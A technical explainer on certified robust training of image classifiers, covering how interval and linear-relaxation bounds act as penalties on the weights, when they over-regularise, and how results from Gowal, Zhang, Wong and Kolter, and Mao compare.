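# Over-regularisation in robust training: why robustness bounds shrink weights and leave network capacity unused

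## What is robust training, and when is it over-regularised?

Robust training means training a neural network so that small changes to its input do not change its answer. In its strictest form, it also aims for a proof that, for a given photograph, no change below a stated size can flip the label. Methods that make such proofs possible minimise a computed bound on the network's worst-case loss. That bound grows with the size of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so minimising it also pushes the weights towards zero. Engineers call pressure towards smaller or simpler solutions regularisation, and a moderate amount usually helps.

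A larger network tends to fit its data better in ordinary training, but this gain can vanish in training for provable robustness. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) doubled the width of a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the larger of the two perturbation sizes they tried, the share of test images with a proof of robustness fell from 34.17 to 33.98 percent. This was the only setting in their comparison where the wider network did worse, but most of the gains elsewhere were under one percentage point. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed that this kind of training switches off a large part of the network's units. One explanation for both findings is that the penalty implicit in the bound is too strong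 and keeps the network from performing as well as its size would allow.

### Attacks, bounds and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, but which still looks normal to a person. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input coordinate, which for an image means any colour value of any pixel. This limits the l-infinity norm of the change. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

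Training for robustness is then a min-max problem. For an input $x$ with label $y$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $L$ that is high when the network errs, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the robust loss, the highest loss that any perturbation of the input within the allowed radius can cause. Proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so nobody expects an exact method to run in manageable time on every large network. Training therefore has to use an estimate, which can be higher or lower than the true robust loss.

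Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss from below. An attack searches the allowed region for a damaging input, and the network trains on whatever the attack finds, which may not be the worst input. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points failed to make a network misread a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search at the same radius of 0.1 found an alteration that the network read as a two.

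Certified training estimates from above. A bounding procedure computes a number that the robust loss cannot exceed, and training minimises that number. The two estimates bracket the truth:

$$\text{loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{robust loss} \;\le\; \text{certified loss}.$$

A low certified loss guarantees a low robust loss, but the certified loss can be much higher than the robust loss. Most problems with over-regularisation start with this gap. When it is large, training may reduce the certified loss mainly by narrowing the gap, which somewhat limits what the network can express.

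Researchers evaluate the trained network using three accuracies. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, can show that no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports all three for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Ordinary training reached 91.27 percent natural accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD reached 78.71 percent natural and 35.93 percent adversarial accuracy. Its certified accuracy was near zero, as the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Training on interval bounds reached 48.51 percent natural, 35.48 percent adversarial and 35.28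 percent certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used two verifiers to check the same small network, which had been trained with interval bounds on handwritten digits at radius 0.3. Interval bounds failed to certify 10.68 percent of the digits. CROWN, which usually gives much tighter bounds, failed on 65.26 percent. Comparing two training methods therefore means little unless both are checked with the same verifier, preferably a strong one.

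### How a bound passes through a network

The simplest bounding procedure is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every unit a lower and an upper value and passes these intervals from layer to layer. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If the incoming intervals have centres $\mu$ and radii $r$, Gowal and colleagues compute the outgoing ones as

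$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU, the usual switch that follows such a layer, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. It never decreases, so it suffices to apply it to both ends, which gives the interval from $\max(0, \mu'-r')$ to $\max(0, \mu'+r')$.

Suppose a unit has weights 1 and −2, bias 1, and inputs 0.5 and 0.4. The centre of its interval before the ReLU is 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7. An input radius of 0.1 gives an outgoing radius of 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the value before the ReLU lies between 0.4 and 1.0. At an input radius of 0.3, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.6. The factor 3 is the sum of the absolute weights in that row of the matrix. The largest such sum over all rows is the l-infinity induced norm of the matrix, which determines the widest interval the first layer can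 produce from a given input radius ε.

After the last layer, the procedure computes the certified margin, a proven lower bound on how far the true class's score exceeds another class's score. If the margins over all the other classes are positive, the network is proven robust on that input. Training uses the negated margins in place of the ordinary scores in the usual cross-entropy loss, which gives an upper bound on the robust loss.

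IBP is loose because it ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1, one hidden unit computes their sum, another their difference, and the output adds the two hidden values. The second input cancels, so the output ranges from −2 to 2. IBP adds the two hidden intervals, each from −2 to 2, as if they were independent, and gets −4 to 4. Dividing the optimal width by the IBP width gives the propagation tightness, here 0.5; at 1 the IBP interval is exact. Training can greatly reduce this looseness. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255, IBP alone gave a certified error of 68.44 percent, and a solver that needs far more computation gave 67.96 percent.

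A linear relaxation keeps more of the dependence. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) encloses the graph of each ReLU whose input may have either sign in a triangle formed by two straight lines below the graph and one above. Chaining these lines through the layers bounds the output by linear functions of the input, which preserves cancellations like the one above. This requires more computation than IBP. In Gowal and colleagues' timings on a small digit network, IBP training took 3.5 seconds per pass over the data, while a later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

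The same intervals determine whether each ReLU unit is active, inactive or unstable over the allowed perturbations of one input. A unit is active if its lower bound before the ReLU is at least zero, inactive if its upper bound is at most zero, and unstable if the interval straddles zero. The example unit is active at radius 0.1 and unstable at 0.3; with a bias of −1 it would be inactive at 0.1. The linear relaxation is exact for active and inactive units, so all of its slack comes from the unstable ones.

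A unit that is inactive for one input may still be useful for another, but a dead unit outputs zero for every input in the data. It also passes back no gradient, so training rarely revives it. Shi and colleagues use the words "inactive" and "dead" almost interchangeably, which is reasonable when the same units are inactive for input after input, but in general the number of inactive units can differ from the number of dead ones. A less strict measure is model utilisation, the share of units that unperturbed inputs activate.

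### A test for too much

The term "over-regularises" entered this literature when Zhang and colleagues conjectured that training on linear relaxations over-regularises a network, especially at larger radii. Later authors use the term more loosely. For instance, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits earlier work with observing that over-regularisation worsens the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. A testable definition is that training is over-regularised if weakening the penalty, with the network, data and verifier unchanged, raises certified accuracy on new data. Small weights or idle units alone don't show over-regularisation, because a network might perform better with both.

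SABR, a 2023 training method, makes this test easy. It uses an attack to find a damaging point, then applies IBP only to a small box around that point, whose side is a fraction λ of the full region's. At λ = 1 this is plain IBP, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 raised both natural and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4, below which certified accuracy fell. In the *CTBENCH* runs at that radius, SABR certified 63.61 percent of images and plain IBP 55.99 percent. By this test, plain IBP is over-regularised at 2/255. Some of the gain may not come from the weaker penalty, however, because a smaller box also brings the estimate closer to the true robust loss.

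At 8/255, it is much less clear whether IBP over-regularises. Mao and colleagues report certified accuracy of 35.34 percent for SABR and 35.28 percent for IBP, a negligible difference, although natural accuracy is 52.71 percent for SABR and 48.51 percent for IBP. A penalty that lowers natural accuracy by four points without raising certified accuracy is wasteful, but it does not meet the definition of over-regularisation. This result is hard to explain if over-regularisation simply grows with the penalty, because IBP's penalty is heavier at the larger radius.

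The "new data" condition matters because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set itself. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method at both radii, though holding out a fifth of the training images may explain part of the drop. Anyone who tries ten penalty strengths and keeps the best test score will find some apparent benefit by luck alone. Luck could explain a gap of half a point, but probably not one of more than seven points, like the gap at 2/255.

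### Conditions that look similar

Useful regularisation is a weaker form of the same constraint that causes over-regularisation. Weakening a useful penalty lowers certified accuracy on new data, whereas weakening an excessive one raises it. Gowal and colleagues trained a digit classifier at radius 0.2, tested it at 0.1, and report that training at a larger radius than the tested one generalises better. *CTBENCH* added a second, explicit penalty on the sum of absolute weights to IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the lightest penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45 to 55.99 percent, and heavier ones lowered it, to 54.11 percent at the heaviest. At 8/255, even the lightest penalty lowered it from 35.28 to 34.36 percent, as would be expected if IBP alone already regularises enough at the larger radius. These are single runs, though, and on handwritten digits the extra penalty helped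 at the large radius too.

Overfitting calls for the opposite remedy. An overfitted network does well on its training images and poorly on new ones, so certified accuracy on the training set helps distinguish the two problems. If it is high, the penalty did not stop the network from fitting. Mao and colleagues measured it for CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers, trained with IBP at radius 2/255, and found that it peaked at 7 layers and then dropped. Overfitting cannot produce that drop. Difficulty in optimising deeper networks might, but propagation tightness rose again beyond 7 layers, which favours the penalty as the explanation. However, *CTBENCH* often found overfitting in certified training when it reused published settings.

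A network that is too small also scores badly on both training and new images. One check is to widen it, and the result at the start of this section suggests that width was not what limited IBP at 8/255. However, widening does not isolate the effect of capacity, because a wider network can also start with a looser bound. Mao and colleagues prove that propagation tightness falls in proportion to one over the square root of the width in a randomly initialised two-layer linear network. A cleaner test is to weaken the penalty and keep the size fixed. If certified accuracy on the training images then rises, the network already had enough capacity for the better solution.

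The loss of natural accuracy that any robust classifier would suffer is the hardest to separate from over-regularisation. If two photographs of different classes lie within the perturbation radius of each other, or if the most informative detail in an image is also the easiest to disrupt, a robust classifier has to lose some natural accuracy. A given loss was avoidable if another network has higher natural accuracy at the same radius and certified accuracy that is at least as high. Kaulen and colleagues search for such networks systematically by tuning each method over the whole trade-off between the two accuracies. For SABR at 2/255, they found settings that beat the earlier published results by more than one percentage point on both, so the earlier networks had lost more accuracy than necessary. A search that finds no better network is only weak evidence that the loss was unavoidable, because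 a better network may exist that no one has found yet.

Results from adversarial training suggest that the unavoidable loss of accuracy could be far smaller than the loss in certified training. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* resisted attack about as often as the IBP-trained one, and its natural accuracy was thirty points higher. But almost none of its robustness has been proved. Current methods may lose those thirty points by making robustness provable, or the gap may partly exist because nobody has yet found the stronger attacks that would break the PGD-trained network.

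## Why does a robustness bound act as a penalty on the weights?

A network with larger weights turns the same input change into a larger output change, so a bound on the worst-case loss grows with the weights. For a linear classifier the relation is exact, and we can calculate the perturbation radius at which training sets every weight to zero. A similar relation holds for deep networks, although biases and normalisation layers complicate it.

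### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier computes the score $w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by its sign. Its margin on an input is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε does the most damage by moving every coordinate against the true class. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |w_j|$ for coordinate $j$, so the worst-case margin is

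$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b\big) \;=\; y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where the l1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. There is no looseness here, because the best attack and the interval bound both give this number.

The subtracted term can be large even when every weight is small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the images, and 99 percent once an attacker could change each pixel by 0.25. Each image has 784 pixels, so if the absolute values of the weights average only 0.01, they sum to 7.84, and the attacker lowers the margin by 0.25 × 7.84 = 1.96.

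Logistic regression trains a linear classifier with the loss $\phi(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the robust loss is simply the loss at the worst-case margin:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big).$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same substitution works for a broad class of convex losses that never increase with the margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that the version printed by Goodfellow and colleagues mishandles the label, so the norm term lowers the loss for one of the two classes.

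### A penalty inside the loss

The usual way to penalise weights is weight decay, which in its l1 form adds $\lambda \|w\|_1$ to the loss. Robust training puts $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ inside the function $\phi$ instead, and the gradient shows what difference this makes. Writing $M$ for the worst-case margin, the derivative of the robust loss with respect to one weight is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{1+e^{M}} \big( y x_j - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j) \big) \right].$$

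The fraction in front is 0.5 when $M = 0$ and about 0.007 when $M = 5$. An example with a large margin therefore adds almost no penalty, whereas weight decay is the same at every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the most significant difference between the two. They also warn that the penalty may never fade in a model that underfits, because such a model can't reach large margins, and that robust training then makes the underfitting worse.

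The same fraction also multiplies the data term $y x_j$, so the penalty and the data term shrink in proportion on each example. This shrinking still affects the final weights. If some direction of $w$ gives every training example a positive worst-case margin, lengthening $w$ in that direction keeps lowering the loss, and the weights grow without limit, whereas weight decay would keep them finite. If no such direction exists, the examples with negative worst-case margins dominate the gradient, because their fraction lies between 0.5 and 1.

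Goodfellow and colleagues tried both penalties on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training on handwritten digits gave good results at ε = 0.25. With weight decay on the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left training error above 5 percent. Smaller coefficients allowed training but brought no benefit. One reason they give is that weight decay treats each output as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. Certified training makes a milder version of this assumption, because it computes the worst margin against each of the other classes separately and then combines these margins in one loss.

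*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* argues that a constant penalty is not a drawback if λ is tuned carefully. It also notes that Goodfellow and colleagues reported no experiment with weight decay on logistic regression, the model their argument is based on. This is a fair objection, and the maxout comparison does not answer it, because applying weight decay to one layer of a deep network is different from applying it to logistic regression. But the two penalties differ mathematically, whichever works better in practice.

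In one setting, robust training is exactly equivalent to penalising the norm of the weights. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses the hinge loss, $\max(1 - m, 0)$, where $m$ is the margin, and gives the attacker a single budget $c$ to spread over the whole training set. If no linear classifier separates the training data, the worst-case total loss equals the ordinary total plus $c\|w\|$. The norm is l1 if the perturbations are measured in l-infinity. The attacker can't add more than $c\|w\|$ because the hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of lost margin. The attacker can add exactly that much by using the whole budget on a misclassified example, and every linear classifier has at least one.

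Robust training of neural networks gives every example its own perturbation budget. With the hinge loss, the penalty disappears for each example once its worst-case margin passes 1. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative, because with $m$ training examples such budgets can multiply the penalty coefficient by $m$. Their argument is good for random noise but weaker for adversarial examples, since an attacker who alters one photograph can alter the next one just as much.

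### When zero weights are optimal

Suppose that both classes are equally common, so that $y$ averages to zero. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Since $\phi$ is convex, and the bias term averages out,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big) \;\ge\; \phi\Big( \sum_j w_j \mu_j - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| \Big), \qquad \mu_j = \mathbb{E}[y x_j].$$

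The argument of $\phi$ on the right is at most $\sum_j |w_j| (|\mu_j| - \varepsilon)$. If ε is at least as large as every $|\mu_j|$, this sum can't be positive, so the robust loss is at least $\phi(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. The classifier with $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ has exactly this loss, so it is optimal. If some $|\mu_j|$ exceeds ε, a small weight on that feature, with the sign of $\mu_j$, lowers the loss below log 2. So the threshold for ε is the largest $|\mu_j|$.

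With balanced classes, $|\mu_j|$ is half the distance between the two class averages of feature $j$, so at the threshold an attacker who shifts every input by ε can make the class averages coincide in every feature. The classes may still differ in other ways, such as spread, but a linear classifier with this loss gains nothing from those differences.

An example shows how features drop out on the way to the threshold. Let three features be independent of one another within each class, with class means of ±0.5, ±0.2 and ±0.05. One unit of weight on feature $j$, with the right sign, changes the average worst-case margin by $|\mu_j| - \varepsilon$:

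| Class means | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ±0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| ±0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

Feature $j$ gets a non-zero weight only if $|\mu_j| > \varepsilon$. With the class and the other features fixed, Jensen's inequality shows that setting the feature's weight to zero can't raise the loss if $|\mu_j| \le \varepsilon$. At ε = 0.1 the optimal classifier gives zero weight to the third feature, at 0.3 it also gives zero weight to the second, and at 0.5 all the weights are zero.

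This rule for single features needs the independence assumption. Suppose the first feature is $0.5y$ plus noise, and the second is a copy of that noise. The second feature contains no information about the class on its own, but subtracting it from the first leaves exactly $0.5y$, so it should get a nonzero weight at a small radius. The threshold for the whole classifier does not need independence, because the first application of Jensen's inequality does not use it.

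Ribeiro and colleagues prove a matching threshold for linear regression with squared error. For a matrix $X$ whose rows are the inputs and a vector $y$ of targets, zero weights are optimal if and only if

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\|X^\top y\|_\infty}{\|y\|_1}.$$

If the targets are class labels of ±1, the denominator is the number of examples, and the right-hand side is the largest absolute average of $y x_j$ over the training set. This equals the logistic threshold because near $w = 0$ both losses fall in proportion to the average margin minus $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$.

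The weights can drop to zero abruptly at the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues consider a single example with target 1 and an input of length 1, with the perturbation limited in l2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length). For any radius below 1 the optimal model fits the example exactly, and for any radius above 1 its weights are zero. More generally, they find that a model with more weights than training examples fits the training data exactly at every radius up to a positive limit. The Lasso, which is linear regression with an added l1 penalty, reaches an exact fit only as its penalty goes to zero. With fewer weights than examples, l-infinity training and the Lasso can give almost the same results. On ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, their coefficients followed nearly identical paths.

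Training can over-regularise, by the previous section's test, even when the bound is tight, as it is here. For example, a single feature might have $yx$ equal to 1 on 80 percent of the examples and −2 on the rest, with the same proportions in each class. The average of $yx$ is 0.4, so training at ε = 0.5 sets the weight to zero, and the resulting constant classifier is right on only half of the examples. Training at ε = 0.3 gives a positive weight, and that classifier is provably right on 80 percent of the examples at radius 0.5. The smaller ε does better because the logistic loss depends on how badly the remaining 20 percent fail, whereas certified accuracy depends only on how many fail, so a tighter bound would not help.

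### From one layer to many

In a deep network, each affine layer multiplies the interval radius by $|W|$, a rule that Shi and colleagues use to study how bounds grow. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it can't widen an interval. Starting from ε at the input, neither end of any output interval can lie further from the unperturbed output than

$$\varepsilon\, \|W_N\|_\infty \|W_{N-1}\|_\infty \cdots \|W_1\|_\infty ,$$

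where $N$ is the number of layers and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the l-infinity induced norm. For the margin between two classes, the l1 norm of the difference between their two rows of $W_N$ replaces the first factor.

Because the bound multiplies the layers' norms together, it is very sensitive to the weights. Seven layers with an induced norm of 2 each have a product of 128, so at a radius of 8/255 an output could move by about 4.0. Reducing every weight by ten percent cuts this to about 1.9. Training can therefore narrow the bound a lot with a modest change in each layer. The actual interval may be much narrower than the one calculated from the product, because a unit that stays off passes on an interval of zero width. Switching units off can therefore also narrow the bound, without shrinking the weights.

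Cross-entropy rises by no more than the largest drop in any margin, so the certified loss is at most the ordinary loss plus this quantity, computed for the worst pair of classes. An explicit penalty on the product of norms would therefore be at least as pessimistic as interval training. This matches what Goodfellow and colleagues found for weight decay in the linear case.

Interval bounds can be very loose on an untrained network. Wong and Kolter computed simple layer-by-layer bounds for a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05, its first output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the layer-by-layer bound ran from −11.68 to 13.47. With a bound this loose, nearly all of the certified loss at the start of training reflects the size of the weights rather than real vulnerability.

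For linear relaxations, Zhang and colleagues write the slopes of the bounding linear function as a product of matrices,

$$A = W_N D_{N-1} W_{N-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 ,$$

where the diagonal matrices $D$ hold the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs. They argue that tightening this bound implicitly penalises the induced norms of the weight matrices. The argument is plausible, but it is only an intuition. The bound depends on the l1 norms of the rows of $A$, and these can be small while the separate matrices are large, since positive and negative paths through the network can cancel. In the earlier example with a sum and a difference, $A$ is the row (2, 0), with norm 2, while the product of the induced norms is 4. Training can thus tighten a linear relaxation through cancellation as well as through smaller weights.

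### The terms of Wong and Kolter's bound

Wong and Kolter derive their bound by treating the search for the worst margin over the relaxed network as a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They found that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network computes a permitted solution to the dual.

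The pass starts at the output with $\nu_{N+1} = -c$, where the vector $c$ has 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival class and 0 elsewhere. It then repeats two steps down to the input. Multiplying by the transposed weights gives $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$. Multiplying each entry by the slope of its ReLU gives $\nu_i$, where the slope is 0 for an inactive unit, 1 for an active one, and $u/(u-l)$ for an unstable one whose input ranges from $l$ to $u$. The certified margin is

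$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon \|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{N} \sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} l_{ij}\, [\nu_{ij}]_+ ,$$

where $[\nu]_+$ means $\nu$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The first two terms evaluate a linear function at the unperturbed input, with slopes $-\hat\nu_1$ and a constant that collects the biases. The third term is the linear classifier's penalty, with $-\hat\nu_1$ in place of $w$. Wong and Kolter attribute the sparse filters of their trained digit network to this term. The last term is never positive, because an unstable unit has a negative lower bound $l$. It subtracts the slack of the relaxation for each unstable unit that can reduce the margin.

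The unstable unit from the previous section gives an example of these terms. It had weights 1 and −2, bias 1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.4, and at ε = 0.3 its value before the ReLU ranged from −0.2 to 1.6. Let the margin be 2 minus the unit's output. The relaxation has slope 1.6/1.8, or about 0.889, so the linear function has coefficients −0.889 and 1.778 on the inputs, and its value at the unperturbed input is 2 − 0.889 × 0.7 = 1.378. The norm term subtracts 0.3 × (0.889 + 1.778) = 0.8, and the unstable unit subtracts 0.2 × 0.889 = 0.178. This leaves 0.4, which is also the true worst case, since the unit's output can reach 1.6. The bound is exact for this one unit, but in larger networks the relaxation errors usually add up.

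A larger radius thus lowers the bound in two ways, by multiplying the norm term and by making more units unstable. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extends the bound to networks with skip connections and to other perturbation norms. The penalty is still −ε times the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, which is l1 for l-infinity perturbations and l2 for l2 perturbations.

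### When the whole scale collapses

In the linear case, a large enough radius makes zero the best choice among all possible weights. For deep networks, a similar result holds along any fixed direction of the weights. If each of the $N$ weight matrices in a ReLU network without biases is multiplied by the same positive factor $t$, each unit's value and both ends of its interval scale by the same power of $t$, so the unit stays active, inactive or unstable. This multiplies the clean margin, the width of the bound and the certified margin $M$ by $s = t^N$. The same holds for linear relaxations, because the slope $u/(u-l)$ does not change when $u$ and $l$ are multiplied by the same factor.

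With two classes, the certified loss along this direction is $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(sM)$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi(sM) \;\ge\; \phi\big(s\, \mathbb{E}[M]\big),$$

and if the average certified margin is zero or negative, the right-hand side is at least $\phi(0)$. Shrinking the weights to zero is then optimal. If the average is positive, some positive scale does better than zero. With $K$ equally common classes, the condition applies to the certified margin averaged over both the inputs and the wrong classes, and the loss at zero is $\log K$. For ten classes this is 2.30, so a certified loss that settles near 2.30 suggests a collapse.

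Rescaling the weights can't make a direction's negative average positive, because it changes the clean margin and the bound width in the same proportion. Only changing the direction can, by raising the margins relative to the widths. Zero weights are optimal for the whole network only if every direction has an average of zero or less, and the argument doesn't show that this happens at realistic radii.

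The optimal scale also shrinks before the average margin reaches zero. Suppose half the inputs have a certified margin of 2 and the other half −1. The average is 0.5, yet the loss is lowest when all the margins are 0.42 times their present size, because the logistic loss gives more weight to the negative margins. In a seven-layer network, reducing each matrix by about 12 percent shrinks the margins by this much. If the negative margins were −2 instead, the average margin and the optimal scale would both be zero.

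Shrinking the weights without changing their direction does not by itself lower accuracy. It multiplies all of the network's margins by a positive number, which leaves their signs unchanged, so natural and certified accuracy stay the same until the scale reaches zero. But halving all the weights in a seven-layer network makes the gradient of the outputs with respect to each weight matrix 64 times smaller, so plain gradient descent may take a long time to find a better direction. The l1 terms can also change the direction and remove useful features, as they did in the linear example.

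### Biases and normalisation layers

Biases do not prevent this collapse. In any network that ends in an affine layer, multiplying that layer's weights and bias by $s$ multiplies all the certified margins by $s$, whatever the earlier layers contain. If the hidden layers have biases, however, shrinking all the weight matrices together no longer scales every margin by the same factor, so it may also change which inputs the network classifies correctly.

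An output bias matters more when one class is more common, because a network whose weights have all vanished can still use the bias to predict that class. If the common class makes up 90 percent of the data, the loss is about 0.33 rather than 0.693, and the network has a trivial proof of robustness on 90 percent of the inputs. In the linear case the threshold hardly changes. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that, with an optimal bias, the weights vanish once ε reaches half the largest distance between the class means, whatever the class proportions.

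In the hidden layers, a bias shifts an affine layer's interval up or down without changing its width. Wong and colleagues note the same separation in the dual bound, where biases appear in the objective but not in the backward network. Biases can still affect width indirectly, because a sufficiently negative bias holds a unit at zero, and the unit then adds no width to later layers even if its weights are large.

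Batch normalisation changes the argument more. It subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs, divides by the standard deviation $s_j$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and a learned shift. The bound does not formally cover an operation that depends on the whole batch, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, so they treat the scaling and shifting as fixed. Shi and colleagues compute both from unperturbed data. The interval radius after an affine layer and its normalisation is then

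$$r'_j = \frac{|\gamma_j|}{s_j} \sum_k |W_{jk}|\, r_k .$$

Halving the weights of unit $j$ also halves $s_j$, so the radius stays the same, apart from a small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. Training can therefore no longer tighten the bound by shrinking this matrix as a whole. The bound can still tighten if training reduces $\gamma_j$, shrinks the last layer when no normalisation follows it, or produces weights that give a narrow interval relative to how much the unit varies between ordinary inputs. The norm of a raw weight matrix is thus a poor measure of the penalty in a normalised network, and a fair comparison has to include the factor $|\gamma_j|/s_j$.

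## Do the weights really shrink, and under which bounds?

Whether the weights shrink in practice depends on the bound. In the experiment that led to the claim, one layer's weights stopped growing and then shrank when training used a linear relaxation, but kept growing when it used a method based mainly on interval bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can still constrain a network severely while the network's weights grow, because it restricts how positive and negative weights can combine.

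### The experiment behind the claim

Zhang and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and raised ε steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs (passes over the training data). They tracked the l-infinity induced norm of the second convolutional layer under two training methods, the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues and their own CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the intervals inside the network and a linear relaxation only for the final margins.

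In the first version of the CROWN-IBP paper, from June 2019, the weight norm under the linear relaxation began to fall at about epoch 30, when ε had reached 0.15. The verified error, which is the share of digits without a proof of robustness, began to rise at the same time. Under CROWN-IBP the norm rose throughout, and the verified error did not increase much as ε approached 0.3. The verified error was 0.50 for the linear relaxation and 0.11 for CROWN-IBP.

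In a later version, the effect is weaker. The norm under the linear relaxation stays flat and then falls slightly from about epoch 40, when ε is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues state in the first version that the linear relaxation over-regularises the network and severely reduces what it can represent. In the later version, they "conjecture" this and write that the error rises "possibly due to the lack of capacity", although they still present over-regularisation as a finding in other passages.

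One layer of one small network is weak evidence for a general claim about linear relaxations. The experiment also doesn't show whether the limited weight growth caused training to fail or resulted from the failure. By the scaling argument in the previous section, larger weights lower the certified loss when most certified margins are positive, and smaller weights lower it when enough of them are negative. Half of the digits had no proof under the linear relaxation, so many margins were negative, and that alone could have stopped the norm from growing, whatever made training fail. A test for over-regularisation would have to weaken the penalty and check whether the verified error at 0.3 improves.

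CROWN-IBP is also an awkward comparison because its bound changes during training. The first version starts with the linear bound on the margins and gradually shifts to the pure IBP bound, so the rising norm reflects training that relied more and more on IBP.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to linearity. They view IBP as an ordinary non-linear network that takes the two ends of the input interval and outputs lower bounds on the margins. They argue that training can shape this network freely and so avoid the norm penalty that comes with a linear bound. As evidence, they checked IBP-trained networks with Wong and colleagues' relaxation, which did even worse than CROWN had in the first section's comparison, failing on 97.77 percent of the digits at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1 it failed on only 8.90 percent, compared with 5.83 percent for IBP.

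A single ReLU unit shows how a usually tighter bound can do worse than IBP. Suppose the value before the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1. IBP bounds the output between 0 and 1, which is exact. Wong and Kolter's fast bound uses a lower line through the origin with slope $u/(u-l) = 0.5$, so it allows an output as low as −0.5, which no ReLU can produce. Training with IBP doesn't discourage units like this one. The linear relaxation can therefore penalise networks that IBP accepts, which makes the conjecture plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that this penalty caused the higher error.

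### How IBP constrains weights that grow

Rescaling the weights scales the IBP interval and the true output range by the same factor, so propagation tightness does not change. IBP can therefore be very loose for a network with small weights and exact for one with large weights.

Mao and colleagues analyse the tightness of IBP bounds in deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no ReLUs. For two layers, the true output radius is ε times the row sums of $|W_2 W_1|$, whereas IBP computes ε times the row sums of $|W_2||W_1|$. IBP takes the absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel.

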